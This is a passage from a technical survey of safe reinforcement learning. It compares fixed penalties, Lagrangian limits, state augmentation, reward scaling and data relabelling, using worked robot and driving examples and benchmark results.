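A penalty doesn't remove the need to estimate danger. If the recorded runs contain no crash, the penalty never appears in the data, however large it is. Massiani and colleagues proved that a finite penalty can guarantee safety, but they note that the proof doesn't apply when a neural network estimates the values. Changing the network's estimates for unsafe states can also change them for safe ones, so a very large penalty could make the agent avoid safe states near a hazard. Whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case is an open question.

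### When some risk is unavoidable

Both proofs assume that an action's result is certain. If a robot's wheels sometimes slip, even its safest policy may fail occasionally. The penalty needed to make the robot choose that policy then depends on how much the policies differ in risk. Suppose one route earns 1 more unit of reward than another but raises the chance of a crash from 1% to 2%. The penalty must exceed 1 / 0.01 = 100 before the robot chooses the safer route. If the risk rises only from 1% to 1.1%, the penalty must exceed 1,000.

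Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, turn this reasoning into a general formula. They look for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of ending in an unsafe state, whatever reward it gives up. Their "Minmax penalty" sets the reward for an unsafe ending just below

(R_min − R_max) × D / K

or just below R_min, if that is lower. R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards. D, the diameter, is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and policies. K, the controllability, is based on how much policies differ in their chance of ending safely, and it takes the smallest such difference between any two of them. If rewards range from −0.1 to 1, D is 20 and K is 0.5, the reward for an unsafe ending has to be below −44.

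This threshold can't be exact for every reward function, although the paper says that any smaller penalty would produce an unsafe policy. Suppose an agent chooses between a safe exit with a reward of 1 and an unsafe exit with a reward of 0. The formula requires a reward below −1 for the unsafe exit, but the agent takes the safe exit without any penalty. The definition of K is also a problem, because K is zero if two different policies are equally safe everywhere. The formula is usable only if such policies count as one.

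Calculating D and K would require knowledge of every policy, so the agent estimates the penalty as the difference between the highest and lowest values it has seen, including its critic's estimates. This estimate can grow each time the agent accidentally enters an unsafe state. In a grid world where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, while larger ones slowed learning when they were too large. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well.

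Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested it on a version of a Safety Gym navigation task in which any collision ended the episode. Over ten training runs, their agent failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrangian agent, both with a cost limit of zero. It received less reward than they did, partly because the task rewards movement towards the goal and the safer agent took longer routes.

The method applies only to harm that ends the run, and it treats every kind of harm as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that a designer may want to treat breaking a vase as less serious than hitting a baby. Minimising risk above all else can also be the wrong aim, because at the junction it would leave the robot waiting forever.

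### A task that no fixed penalty can specify

The results so far concern an agent that should avoid failure completely, or as far as it can, whereas a cost budget can allow some failure. Massiani and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is for no reward or fail for a reward of 1, and that may fail with probability at most 0.1. The agent always fails if the penalty is below 10 and never fails if it is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of failure scores the same. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

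*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that involves no failures. An agent moves between a base and two regions that it has to monitor. From the base, it must go to one of the regions, and from a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can achieve this by choosing between the two available actions with equal probability in every state, so that it spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

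With fixed rewards in place of the two requirements, the agent earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step in the first region and λ₂ for each step in the second. If λ₁ and λ₂ are both below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time, so the two regions get only half of its time instead of the two thirds they need. If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region permanently. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

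This seems to conflict with a well-known theorem that constrained problems of this kind have no *duality gap*. The highest Lagrangian score, Q_r − λ(Q_c − d), that any policy can reach at a given λ is always at least the reward of the best permitted policy. Having no duality gap means that the two are equal at the right λ.

At the junction, with a limit of 2, the highest score is 10 at λ = 0, 9 at λ = 0.5, 8 at λ = 1 and 9 at λ = 2. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the reward of the best permitted mixture. But the shortcut and the detour also score 8 at λ = 1, so the right λ gives the value of the best policy without identifying the policy. In the monitoring task, every policy scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and 1/3 is the largest share of its time that the agent can spend at the base while meeting both requirements.

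Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that doesn't choose at random, but a problem with a cost limit often has none. So when the best permitted policy has to be random, it must tie with at least one policy that isn't. As shown earlier, the best permitted policy often reaches the cost limit exactly, and it often does so by mixing a lower-cost policy with a higher-cost one.

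Soft Actor-Critic and similar methods can reduce this problem because they give their agents a bonus for acting randomly. If the bonus has a weight of 1, the robot chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its penalised value. It then takes the shortcut on a third of its runs when λ is about 1.23, but the designer still has to find that number. At λ = 1, the robot would divide its runs almost equally between the shortcut and the detour, for an average cost of 2.5.

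The choice between a penalty and a limit depends on what the cost represents. For a catastrophe the agent can avoid, such as driving off a cliff, a large fixed penalty is justified in theory, and the main difficulty is getting the agent to learn with it. For a budget, such as gearbox wear or the share of time spent in each region, a fixed penalty can express the limit only in special cases. Collisions in traffic fall between the two because they may be unavoidable under any policy. Massiani and colleagues suggest a limit on risk in such cases because they expect penalties to reduce performance.

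### One penalty across different tasks

A fixed penalty that suits one task can be far too large or too small for another. In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues included an agent that treats cost as negative reward. The table compares this agent with PID-Lagrangian in the rocket-firing task, where the cost limit is about 5. Higher levels of the task have fewer targets, more bystanders and longer distances.

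| Level | Reward: fixed penalty | Cost: fixed penalty | Reward: PID-Lagrangian | Cost: PID-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 43.3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 21.9 | 8.2 | 27.2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 14.5 | 5.0 |

The penalty was too weak on the first level, where the agent's cost was almost five times the limit, and too strong on the third, where the agent gave up most of the reward it could have earned within the limit.

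The change was more abrupt in a task where the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. On the first level, the penalised agent earned a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.8. On the second, it earned 0.01 at a cost of 0.03, so it had practically stopped collecting anything. PID-Lagrangian earned 32.9 at a cost of 5.2 on that level. The second level starts with more harmful items and fewer basic health items, so an agent that moves at random early in training may lose more than it gains and learn to avoid everything.

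Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't by itself replace a separate cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, which gave widely different trade-offs between reward and cost. A designer can search for a weight that meets the limit in one task, but has to repeat the search when the task changes.

### Adding the price to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep the penalised reward but let λ change while the agent operates, and they include λ in the state that the policy observes. During training, the agent learns the best policy for each of many values of λ. During operation, λ starts at zero and follows the usual rule, rising when the agent falls short of a requirement and dropping when it does better than required. The agent switches policy as λ changes.

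This happened in the earlier example when λ cycled at the junction. The oscillation, which designers often try to remove, produced the best permitted mixture. No fixed value of λ can uniquely select that mixture.

Here λ tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement, and the agent switches policies when the shortfall is large enough. In the monitoring task, the agent either stays in a region or leaves it immediately, depending on λ. Neither policy is right by itself, but in a test with 1,000 periods of 10 steps, the agent still spent an average of exactly a third of its time in the first region.

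By the method's theorem, the agent's long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1, and its average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum. Here η is the step size for λ, and B is the largest amount by which a single step can differ from a requirement. The theorem assumes that some policy meets all the requirements with room to spare and that short periods of operation give unbiased estimates of the long-run averages. At the junction, if each run counts as a step, η = 0.3 and B = 2. The optimum is 8, so the average reward is at least 8 − 0.6 = 7.4.

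The agent must keep updating λ for as long as it operates. If a designer stops training an ordinary Lagrangian agent and keeps only the final policy, the robot at the junction will always take the shortcut or always take the detour, depending on when training stopped. Continuing to train during operation avoids this, but the agent must then relearn its policy whenever λ crosses a threshold. In the monitoring task, an agent trained this way switched about 8,000 periods late, so it fell further behind on its requirements.

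The guarantee covers only long-run averages. Starting from λ = 0, the robot takes the shortcut on its first two runs, so if someone resets λ every two runs, it will always take the shortcut. Adding λ to the state is therefore suitable for enforcing budgets over a long period of operation, but not for preventing accidents that must never happen.

### Adding the cost so far to the state

Another option is to include the cost incurred so far in the current run in the policy's input. A robot can then behave differently in the same place depending on whether it has used up its allowance. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a penalty of λ times the run's total cost, applied only if that total exceeds the limit.

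At the junction, suppose every shortcut costs exactly 4 and every detour exactly 1. With a limit of 2, the shortcut is over the limit and scores 10 − 4λ, while the detour is under it and keeps its full reward of 7. The robot takes the detour whenever λ exceeds 0.75, however large λ becomes. With an ordinary penalty, a λ above 7 would have made it wait. Guessing λ too high is therefore much less harmful, but the method in effect replaces the limit on average cost with a limit on each run's cost, and the robot still never finds the mixture of shortcuts and detours that earns 8 on average.

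Jiang and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is enough to keep the average cost within the limit if

λ ≥ (best reward with no limit − best reward if no run exceeds the limit) / φ

where φ is the limit minus the largest expected cost that any policy can incur through runs that stay within it. At the junction this gives (10 − 7) / (2 − 1) = 3, four times the penalty that the robot actually needs. If some policy can spend exactly the whole limit on every run, φ is zero and the theorem gives no finite penalty. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy never exceeds the limit in any run, provided that such a policy exists.

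Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a later version of the paper, compare their penalty with the Lagrangian one in a small example. An agent chooses among three routes. Two of them earn 8 at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The limit is 4, and the agent must choose each route at least 10% of the time. Their penalty produces a safe policy at λ = 1.1, while the Lagrangian penalty needs 2.6. Both lead to the same policy, which takes the third route 80% of the time and earns 4. (The paper gives its average cost as 3.8, but the route costs imply 3.4.)

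Neither penalty leads to the best permitted policy. An agent that took the third route half the time would average a cost of exactly 4 and a reward of 5.5. The example supports the claim that the new penalty can be smaller, but it shows that adding the accumulated cost to the state doesn't solve the problem of mixtures.

On two Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15, Jiang and colleagues' agent, Safe SAC, earned the highest reward of the methods that met the limit. CPO earned about as much reward on one of the tasks but exceeded the limit. In a grid world, fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 10 all gave good results, so the exact size mattered little within that range. A penalty of 0.001 gave results similar to no penalty, since it is too small to affect the agent much. Safe SAC still depends on estimates of future cost, because it also uses two cost critics to rule out actions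 likely to exceed the limit. These results are therefore not due to the penalty alone.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the same kind of state to meet a stricter requirement, staying within the limit with probability 1. Their method changes the state and the reward but not the learning algorithm, so designers can add it to any standard algorithm. Because the state includes safety information, a policy can also generalise to different limits. Researchers are still extending the approach, for example to limits on long-run averages in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026).

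In HASARD, however, the Sauté agent often exceeded the limit. On the first level of the rocket task, its average cost was 7.1, against a limit of about 5. On the hardest level of the task with platforms over lava, its average cost was 247, while agents that adjusted λ stayed near 50. Making the safe policy optimal doesn't ensure that an agent learns it, especially when the agent has to infer from images both the danger and the value of continuing.

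## What happens when estimated cost scales, cancels or relabels the reward?

A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every unit of cost, and the designer has to guess that amount in advance. Other methods change the reward according to how much harm is likely to follow. When an action looks dangerous, the agent learns from a smaller reward, no reward, or a recorded reward that the designers have lowered. In principle this removes the incentive to break the limit, because reward earned that way no longer counts, but in practice it works only if the cost predictions are good and the rewards are positive.

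### Multiplying by the chance of staying safe

Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, train a critic to estimate the probability that a run will stay within its cost limit. A value of 1 means that the run is certain to be safe, and 0 means that it is certain to break the limit. The agent learns from the product

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) × P(s, a)

where P is that probability. Since P depends on how much of the limit the run has already used up, the state includes the cost so far. The limit therefore applies to each run separately, as in the methods of Jiang and Sootla and their colleagues.

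Suppose every shortcut at the junction costs exactly 4 and every detour exactly 1, with a limit of 2. The shortcut is certain to break the limit, so its reward drops from 10 to 0. The detour keeps its reward of 7, so the robot takes it, without anyone having to find the right value of λ.

The method has more trouble with an option that is only sometimes dangerous. Mhamed and Gu give an example with two actions, one of which breaks the limit half the time. Their figures imply rewards of 200 for the risky action and 20 for the safe one. Multiplying by the probability of safety cuts the risky reward to 100, which is still five times the safe one, so the agent learns an unsafe policy. Their solution is to multiply by P again and again, k times in all:

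| Number of multiplications, k | Risky action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 20 |

The agent switches to the safe action at k = 4. As k grows towards infinity, only the reward from perfectly safe behaviour remains, and Mhamed and Gu prove that the best policy is then certain to be safe. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative and that some safe policy earns a positive reward. If the limit at the junction were 0, waiting would be the only safe option, but it would earn 0, the same as the shortcut and the detour would be worth after cancelling.

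No single finite k is large enough for every task. If a risky action earns ten times as much as a safe one and breaks the limit 10% of the time, k must be at least 22 for the safe action to score higher. Mhamed and Gu used values from 2 to 5, and at k = 5 the risky action keeps 59% of its reward.

The product also doesn't depend on how far a run exceeds the limit. Suppose the shortcut has a cost of 40 one time in ten and no cost otherwise. The average cost is still 4, but the probability of safety is 0.9, so multiplying once gives the shortcut a value of 9 and the robot takes it.

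A very large k does not solve the problem, because sometimes every action carries some risk. In another of the paper's examples, the safer of two actions still breaks the limit 30% of the time. The agent prefers the riskier action at k = 4 and the safer one at k = 8, but at k = 8 both rewards are close to 1 or below, and with an infinite k both would be 0. An agent early in training that breaks the limit on every run has the same problem, since all its rewards vanish. Mhamed and Gu therefore subtract a second term, β(1 − Pᵏ)c, which makes an agent with no safe options reduce its cost instead.

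They tested the method on four tasks with a simulated ball, training it four times on each. Its final reward was similar to that of four other safe methods on most tasks and much higher on one, in which the ball collects blue balls and avoids red ones. Its costs were lower throughout training. It is hard to tell how much the multiplication contributed, because the agent's state also included the cost so far, which helps by itself, and in the collecting task β was 15, so the method was also using an ordinary penalty on cost.

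### A weight that turns negative

Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, use the expected cost instead of a probability. Their method, SMPO, multiplies each reward by the weight

w(x) = [b^d / (b^d − 1)] × [1 − b^(x − d)]

Here x is the cost so far in the run plus the critic's estimate of the cost still to come, d is the limit, and b is a constant, usually 3. The weight is 1 when x is 0 and falls to 0 when x reaches the limit. With a limit of 25 it behaves almost like a switch:

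| Expected total cost, x | Weight on the reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.996 |
| 24 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0 |
| 26 | −2 |
| 28 | −26 |

Zhang and Guo started from a switch that would leave the reward unchanged within the limit and replace it with a large negative number beyond it. They chose a smooth curve instead so that the training algorithm could calculate how a small change in the policy would change the weight. When they removed this part of the calculation, reward rose much more slowly.

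With the junction's limit of 2, the curve is gentler. The detour gets a weight of 0.75 and a modified reward of 5.25. The shortcut would get a weight of −9, but Zhang and Guo cap the critic's estimate at the limit, so its weight is 0 and the robot takes the detour. If the critic estimates the shortcut's cost at 1.8, which is 10% below the limit, the modified reward is 2.2 and the robot still takes the detour. It would take the shortcut only if the estimate fell below about 1.4. How much underestimation the method tolerates depends on the limit, though. At a limit of 25, an estimate 10% below the limit leaves 94% of the reward.

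The critic itself may underestimate cost. To avoid overestimating it, Zhang and Guo added a term to the critic's training objective that pulls every estimate towards zero. If the network fits this objective exactly, each estimate is its target divided by 1.1, and bootstrapping repeats the division at every step. For an agent that incurs a steady cost c per step, with γ = 0.99, the true cost value is 100c, but the critic would settle at about 9c. An agent heading for a total cost of 50 over 1,000 steps would keep nearly all its reward until about halfway through, when its accumulated cost approached 25.

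Even so, SMPO did well on six Safety Gym navigation tasks. With a cost limit of 25 and three training runs per task, its average cost ended very close to the limit. It earned more reward on every task than the Lagrangian version of PPO, a popular on-policy method. CPO earned more than SMPO on two tasks but far exceeded the limit. The limit that SMPO enforced began at 50 and fell to 25 over the first 1.5 million of 10 million training steps. Without the looser early limit, the agent earned much less reward on the harder Goal task, so some of the final reward depended on extra violations early in training.

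### Counting only the reward that passes a test

Xu and colleagues used the simplest kind of scaling, multiplying by exactly 0 or 1, for offline learning. They first considered a more obvious design, adding a cost critic to an ordinary offline method. The resulting policy has to keep its estimated cost within the limit while staying close to the recorded actions, which may be impossible if many of those actions are unsafe.

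The designers could delete the unsafe runs, but those runs often contain the most rewarding steps. A good policy might combine some of these steps with steps from safe runs. Xu and colleagues also saw the conflict between reward and safety when they trained a baseline with two Lagrange multipliers, one for cost and one for distance from the data. The multipliers rose alternately and together outweighed the reward.

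The paper's own method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), treats unfamiliar actions as dangerous instead of using a rule to stay close to the data. It does this in three steps.

First, a generative model of the recorded actions identifies proposed actions that rarely appear in the data. Training then raises the cost estimates for these actions until the estimates average 1.5 times the limit.

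Second, the reward critic counts future reward only if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit. Its training target is

r + γE[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ d) × Q_r(s′, a′)]

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a step earns 1 and the next action has a reward value of 9. With γ = 0.99, the target is 9.91 if that action passes the test and 1 if it fails. A state's reward value therefore drops when the policy is about to do something unsafe there.

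Third, the policy applies the same test to its own choice, maximising 1(Q_c(s, a) ≤ d) × Q_r(s, a).

Xu and colleagues tried replacing the last two steps with maximising Q_r − λQ_c, but it worked badly. Raising the cost of unfamiliar actions also distorts the estimates for similar actions that are in the data, and subtracting λQ_c passes every distortion on to the policy. The test depends only on which side of the limit each estimate falls, so most distortions make no difference.

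At the junction, the shortcut and waiting each score 0 and the detour scores 7, so the robot takes the detour every time. The best mixture of actions would earn 8, but CPQ can't find it because each action has to pass the test by itself and the shortcut never does.

If the critic estimates the shortcut's cost at 1.8, the shortcut passes and regains its full reward of 10. The robot then takes it on every run, at twice the permitted cost. In an online agent, a multiplier driven by measured costs would eventually correct this, but an offline agent has no new runs to measure. Overestimates have equally abrupt effects. If the critic put the detour's cost at 2.1, all three options would score 0, and the robot would have no basis for choosing among them.

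An agent can also reach a state where no action passes the cost check. A car 40 metres from a wall and travelling towards it at 30 metres per second will crash whatever it does, but braking will make the crash less severe. CPQ scores braking and accelerating both 0. FOCAL, a recent method from Keswani and colleagues, avoids this by training its policy to reduce violations in such states and to increase reward elsewhere.

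Sudden jumps are also hard for a critic to learn. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) makes this objection to the penalty of Jiang and colleagues, which applies a run's whole accumulated cost at the step where that cost crosses the limit. CPQ's reward value jumps in a similar way wherever the estimated cost crosses the limit.

Xu and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated cost ends up within the limit, but the true cost could still exceed it if the estimate is too low. They also bound the loss of reward, but the bound contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)³, which is about 4 million when γ = 0.99.

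In the experiments, three simulated robots had to run without straining their motors. Half of the data came from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one. CPQ achieved higher reward than the Lagrangian baselines and stayed within the cost limit. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit because the detector had misclassified some recorded actions as unfamiliar.

CPQ did much worse in later tests. Chen and colleagues ran it on 38 DSRL tasks with a strict cost limit of 10. According to their task-by-task figures, it stayed within the limit on 17 tasks, although they report a total of 14. On 12 of those 17, its normalised reward was 0.02 or less, so it was safe mainly because it did almost nothing. On the four tasks that involve pressing buttons, its cost was between 12 and 40 times the limit. CPQ's check on estimated cost was apparently cancelling too much reward on some tasks and far too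 little on others.

### Why negative rewards turn the method around

All three methods multiply the reward, so they rely on a smaller multiple being worse for the agent, which isn't true when the reward is negative.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner subtracts 12 from its reward on every run to cover electricity. The deduction is the same whatever the robot does, so the best policy doesn't change, but the rewards are now −2 for the shortcut, −5 for the detour and −12 for waiting. The table shows the result of applying each method to these rewards, with accurate cost estimates and the same fixed costs as before.

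| Option | Reward after the charge | SCPO, k = 1 | SMPO | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | −5 | −5 | −3.75 | −5 |
| Waiting | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

All three now choose the shortcut. Cancelling its reward was meant to penalize it, but the reward is now negative, so cancelling it removes a loss. A Lagrangian agent would choose as before, because subtracting 12 from every option doesn't change how they compare.

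This can happen in the standard tests. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the Goal tasks in Safety-Gymnasium give an agent reward for approaching the goal and subtract reward when it retreats, so the total can be negative. Zhang and Guo's argument for the weight assumes that rewards are positive, but they tested SMPO on four Goal tasks from the older Safety Gym suite, which has the same kind of reward.

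Once an agent is over the limit, SMPO's weight is negative, so retreating from the goal earns reward, and it earns more the further over the limit the agent is. A retreat that normally loses 0.01 would gain 0.02 at one unit over the limit and 2.42 at five units over. The published costs stayed close to the limit, so this incentive doesn't seem to have dominated, but the formula doesn't prevent it from doing so.

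Mhamed and Gu deal with the problem by adding a constant u to every reward, large enough to make them all positive. This has a side effect, which shows up when the product is written out:

(r + u) × P = rP − u(1 − P) + u

The last term is the same for every action. The middle term is a fixed penalty of u for breaking the limit, multiplied by the probability of breaking it. In the earlier example, adding 170 to both rewards would make the risky action worth 185 and the safe one 190, so the agent would choose the safe action after a single multiplication. A designer who adds a constant only to avoid negative numbers therefore also sets how cautious the agent will be.

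### Lowering reward values instead of cancelling them

*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* extends CPQ's idea and could avoid this problem. Its method, FASP, raises the cost estimates of dangerous and unfamiliar actions, as CPQ does for unfamiliar ones. FASP also pushes the reward estimates of these actions below a threshold, whereas CPQ multiplies reward by zero.

FASP also uses costs from further ahead to label steps as unsafe. It scores each recorded step by the highest discounted cost over the steps that follow. If every violation has a cost of 1 and the next one is t steps away, the score is 0.95^t. Hao and colleagues use a similar measure, but FASP computes it directly from the recordings. A step is labeled unsafe if its score exceeds a cutoff, so a lower cutoff gives an earlier warning.

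The recordings contain a limited number of dangerous steps, so FASP generates more. It trains a generative model on states and actions together with their scores and remaining costs, and a classifier picks out the generated examples that look unsafe. FASP also collects unfamiliar examples by generating from scores and costs outside the recorded range and keeping the results that the model reconstructs poorly. The two critics then learn to give all these examples a high cost and a low reward.

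The threshold for reward is

r_max − (r_max − r_min) / γ^H

where H is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the harm it causes. This is the formula of Thomas and colleagues with the sign reversed. In their version, it was a reward that the agent received at every step after failing. The proof for FASP treats it in the same way, but the training objective applies it to the total reward value, which is a much larger quantity.

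The difference matters when rewards can be negative. If they range from −1 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 14, the threshold is about −1.3. A safe action followed by a reward of −1 at every step has a value of −100, so an unsafe action with a value just below −1.3 would still rank far higher. Dividing the threshold by 1 − γ would correct this. The objective also restricts only the average value over the dangerous examples, so some of them can stay above the threshold.

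On nine DSRL tasks, with three training runs each, FASP's cost never exceeded 0.21 of the permitted limit, and its normalised reward averaged 0.72. CPQ's normalised reward averaged 0.16, and it broke the cost limit on four tasks. The researchers didn't test FASP with only one of its two corrections, so it isn't clear whether lowering the reward helps beyond what raising the cost achieves alone.

They varied the cutoff from 0.95, which gives one step of warning, to 0.30, which gives 24 steps. Each cell shows normalised reward, then normalised cost.

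| Task | 1 step of warning | 6 steps | 14 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 1.03 / 2.40 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.02 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.97 / 4.50 | 0.83 / 1.13 | 0.86 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| AntVelocity | 1.21 / 2.66 | 0.89 / 1.22 | 0.83 / 0.07 | 0.41 / 0.00 |

With one step of warning, the agent broke the limit on every task, because by then it was usually too late to turn away. With 24 steps, it stayed safe but lost more than half of its reward on two of the tasks. The best setting was 6 steps for CarCircle and 14 for the others, so a designer still has to tune the number of steps for each task.

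### Relabelling recorded trajectories

Chen and colleagues change the reward at an earlier stage, in the recorded data. Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), is a diffusion planner, which drafts a whole trajectory by removing random noise in stages. Its network learns to do this by training on recorded trajectories with noise added. The agent carries out the first few steps of each draft and then plans again.

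SDGD steers the clean-up in two ways. To respect the cost limit, the network makes two predictions at each stage, one using the limit and one ignoring it, and the planner exaggerates the difference between them. If the first prediction is a speed of 5 and the second is 8, the planner might aim for 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. To increase reward, the planner follows the gradient of a learned reward predictor. This also raises cost whenever the reward and cost gradients point in similar directions.

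Relabelling is meant to change the direction of the reward gradient. Before training the reward predictor, Chen and colleagues go through the recorded trajectories and look for any cost in the first f steps, the part that the agent would carry out before planning again. If they find any, they lower the trajectory's recorded return by a penalty p, chosen so that

p > (r_max − r_min)(1 − γ^L) / (1 − γ)

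where L is the length of a plan. The right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst returns that a plan could possibly have. Every trajectory with an early cost therefore ranks below every trajectory without one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and plans are 32 steps long, p has to be more than 27.5.

Later costs don't affect the label, which assumes that the agent will still have time to avoid them when it plans again. If f covers one second of driving, that assumption can fail. A car at 30 metres per second needs almost four seconds to stop, so the relabelled reward can still favour driving towards a wall until a crash is unavoidable. The method relies on its other control, which responds to the cost limit, to prevent this.

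The junction example shows how much relabelling relies on that control. Suppose again that every shortcut costs 4 and every detour costs 1, and that the penalty is 11. If the costs come early in the run, the new labels are −1 for the shortcut, −4 for the detour and 0 for waiting. The reward predictor then ranks waiting highest. It still ranks the shortcut above the detour, because the penalty is the same for a large cost as for a small one. If the costs come later, the labels don't change and the predictor ranks the shortcut highest.

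Relabelling alone does not lead to the detour in either case. The control for the cost limit has to rule out the shortcut first. The planner then takes the detour if its cost comes late and waits if its cost comes early.

Because the labels come from recorded costs, a critic's estimate of 1.8 for the shortcut can't distort them. But the recordings may contain lucky crossings of the yard, and these keep their full return.

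### How well relabelling works

Chen and colleagues compared SDGD with seven other methods on the 38 DSRL tasks, with a limit of 10. SDGD stayed within the limit on 36 tasks, and FISOR, the next best, on 27. They report that SDGD also earned the highest reward of the safe methods on 21 tasks, but their table shows only 20, counting two ties. SDGD's average reward was 0.33, slightly less than FISOR's 0.35.

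These figures come from three training runs per task. On seven of the 36 tasks the normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.98, so a few more runs could easily move some of them over the limit. The two clear failures were both on Circle tasks, with costs of 2.7 and 4.6 times the limit.

The most relevant experiment compares the planner with and without relabelling. Without it, stronger reward guidance raised reward but pushed cost over the limit. With it, cost stayed within the limit, and a larger f made the planner more conservative. This is good evidence that relabelling works as intended. But relabelling isn't enough by itself, because the planner exceeded the limit when Chen and colleagues removed the control for the cost limit.

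They also swapped the two controls, using a learned predictor to control cost and the two-prediction method to control reward. With that version, costs were 1.1 to 9.4 times the limit across all five tasks they tried. They had already found cost predictors unreliable on half-finished drafts. Their mathematical result shows only that relabelling lowers cost relative to the same planner without it, if reducing early violations also reduces total cost. It doesn't show that cost stays within the limit.

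The planner also makes only 2.1 decisions a second on a powerful graphics processor, so the car in the example would travel about 14 metres between decisions.

### Other ways of changing the data

*GAS* (2026) criticizes an earlier form of relabelling, used in the Constrained Decision Transformer, that changed the return of a whole trajectory. According to the paper, this gave the policy false information about the trajectory and hurt both reward and safety. The objection applies less to SDGD, because only its reward predictor uses the altered returns, while its planner learns from the original trajectories.

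*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the rewards unchanged. It deletes the trajectories that exceed the cost limit, then relabels the costs of the rest to match that limit. The policy can therefore learn from every safe trajectory, including those that cost far less than the limit allows.

Simply copying safe runs is perhaps the most awkward comparison for all these methods. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) reports that a policy trained to imitate only the safe trajectories kept to the cost budget on eight of nine DSRL tasks. Giving more weight to individual steps with a high advantage was less reliable. On HalfCheetah and Ant, costs reached 235 and 169 against a budget of 20, even though the weights came from an oracle with information a learner would lack. A learned value did better there because it spread the rare costs to neighbouring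 states, which gave some warning.

In the FASP experiments, the same kind of imitation averaged a reward of 0.56 at a normalised cost of 0.81, while CPQ averaged 0.16 at 2.70. Xu and colleagues had argued that discarding unsafe runs would sacrifice too much reward, and CPQ did earn more than imitation in their own three tasks. On the wider set of tasks, CPQ lost more by cancelling reward than imitation lost by discarding data. FASP still beat imitation on average, with more reward and a tenth of the cost. Xu and colleagues also point out that a policy copied from runs that were safe under one limit can't adapt to a stricter one.

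## Can a policy put safety first without merging the two values?

Penalties, cancelled rewards and relabelled data all put information about cost into the reward. An agent can instead keep the two values separate, using the cost value to determine which actions are allowed and the reward value to choose among them. In benchmark tests, agents of this kind usually stay within their cost limits, and the newest also earn a fair amount of reward. But they depend on finding the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and if no violations are allowed, they sometimes have to give up nearly all their reward.

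### The worst violation ahead

Suppose one run breaks a rule once, by 5 units, and another breaks it five times, by 1 unit each time. Both have a total cost of 5. If the rule must hold at every step, both runs fail, and the agent needs to predict only whether any violation will occur.

The value V_h gives this information directly. It is the largest violation h that an agent will encounter if it acts as safely as possible, and the feasible region contains the states where V_h is zero or less.

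Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 56 metres to stop, so at 58 metres from the wall it is still in the feasible region. If the agent chooses an action ten times a second and coasts for one step, the car will be 55 metres away, too close to stop. Coasting at 58 metres therefore has a positive Q_h, while braking hard does not.

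A designer could also require the cost value V_c to be exactly zero. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that this works badly because a neural network rarely outputs exactly zero. Costs are never negative, so zero is the lowest value V_c can have, and an error of 0.01 would make a safe state look unsafe. V_h can be well below zero in safe states, so a small error there doesn't change its sign.

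### Learning the region from recorded data

Zheng and colleagues built FISOR, the offline method that appeared as a competitor in several earlier tests. It first learns the feasible region, by training Q_h towards the target

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

Ignoring the discount, this is the larger of the violation in the present state and the worst violation after it. V_h(s′) should be the lowest Q_h among the next actions, but a search over all actions would tend to pick out-of-distribution ones whose estimates are far too low. FISOR therefore fits V_h only to the recorded actions, with a squared error that counts nine times as much when V_h is above an action's Q_h as when it is below. This pulls V_h towards the Q_h of the safest recorded actions.

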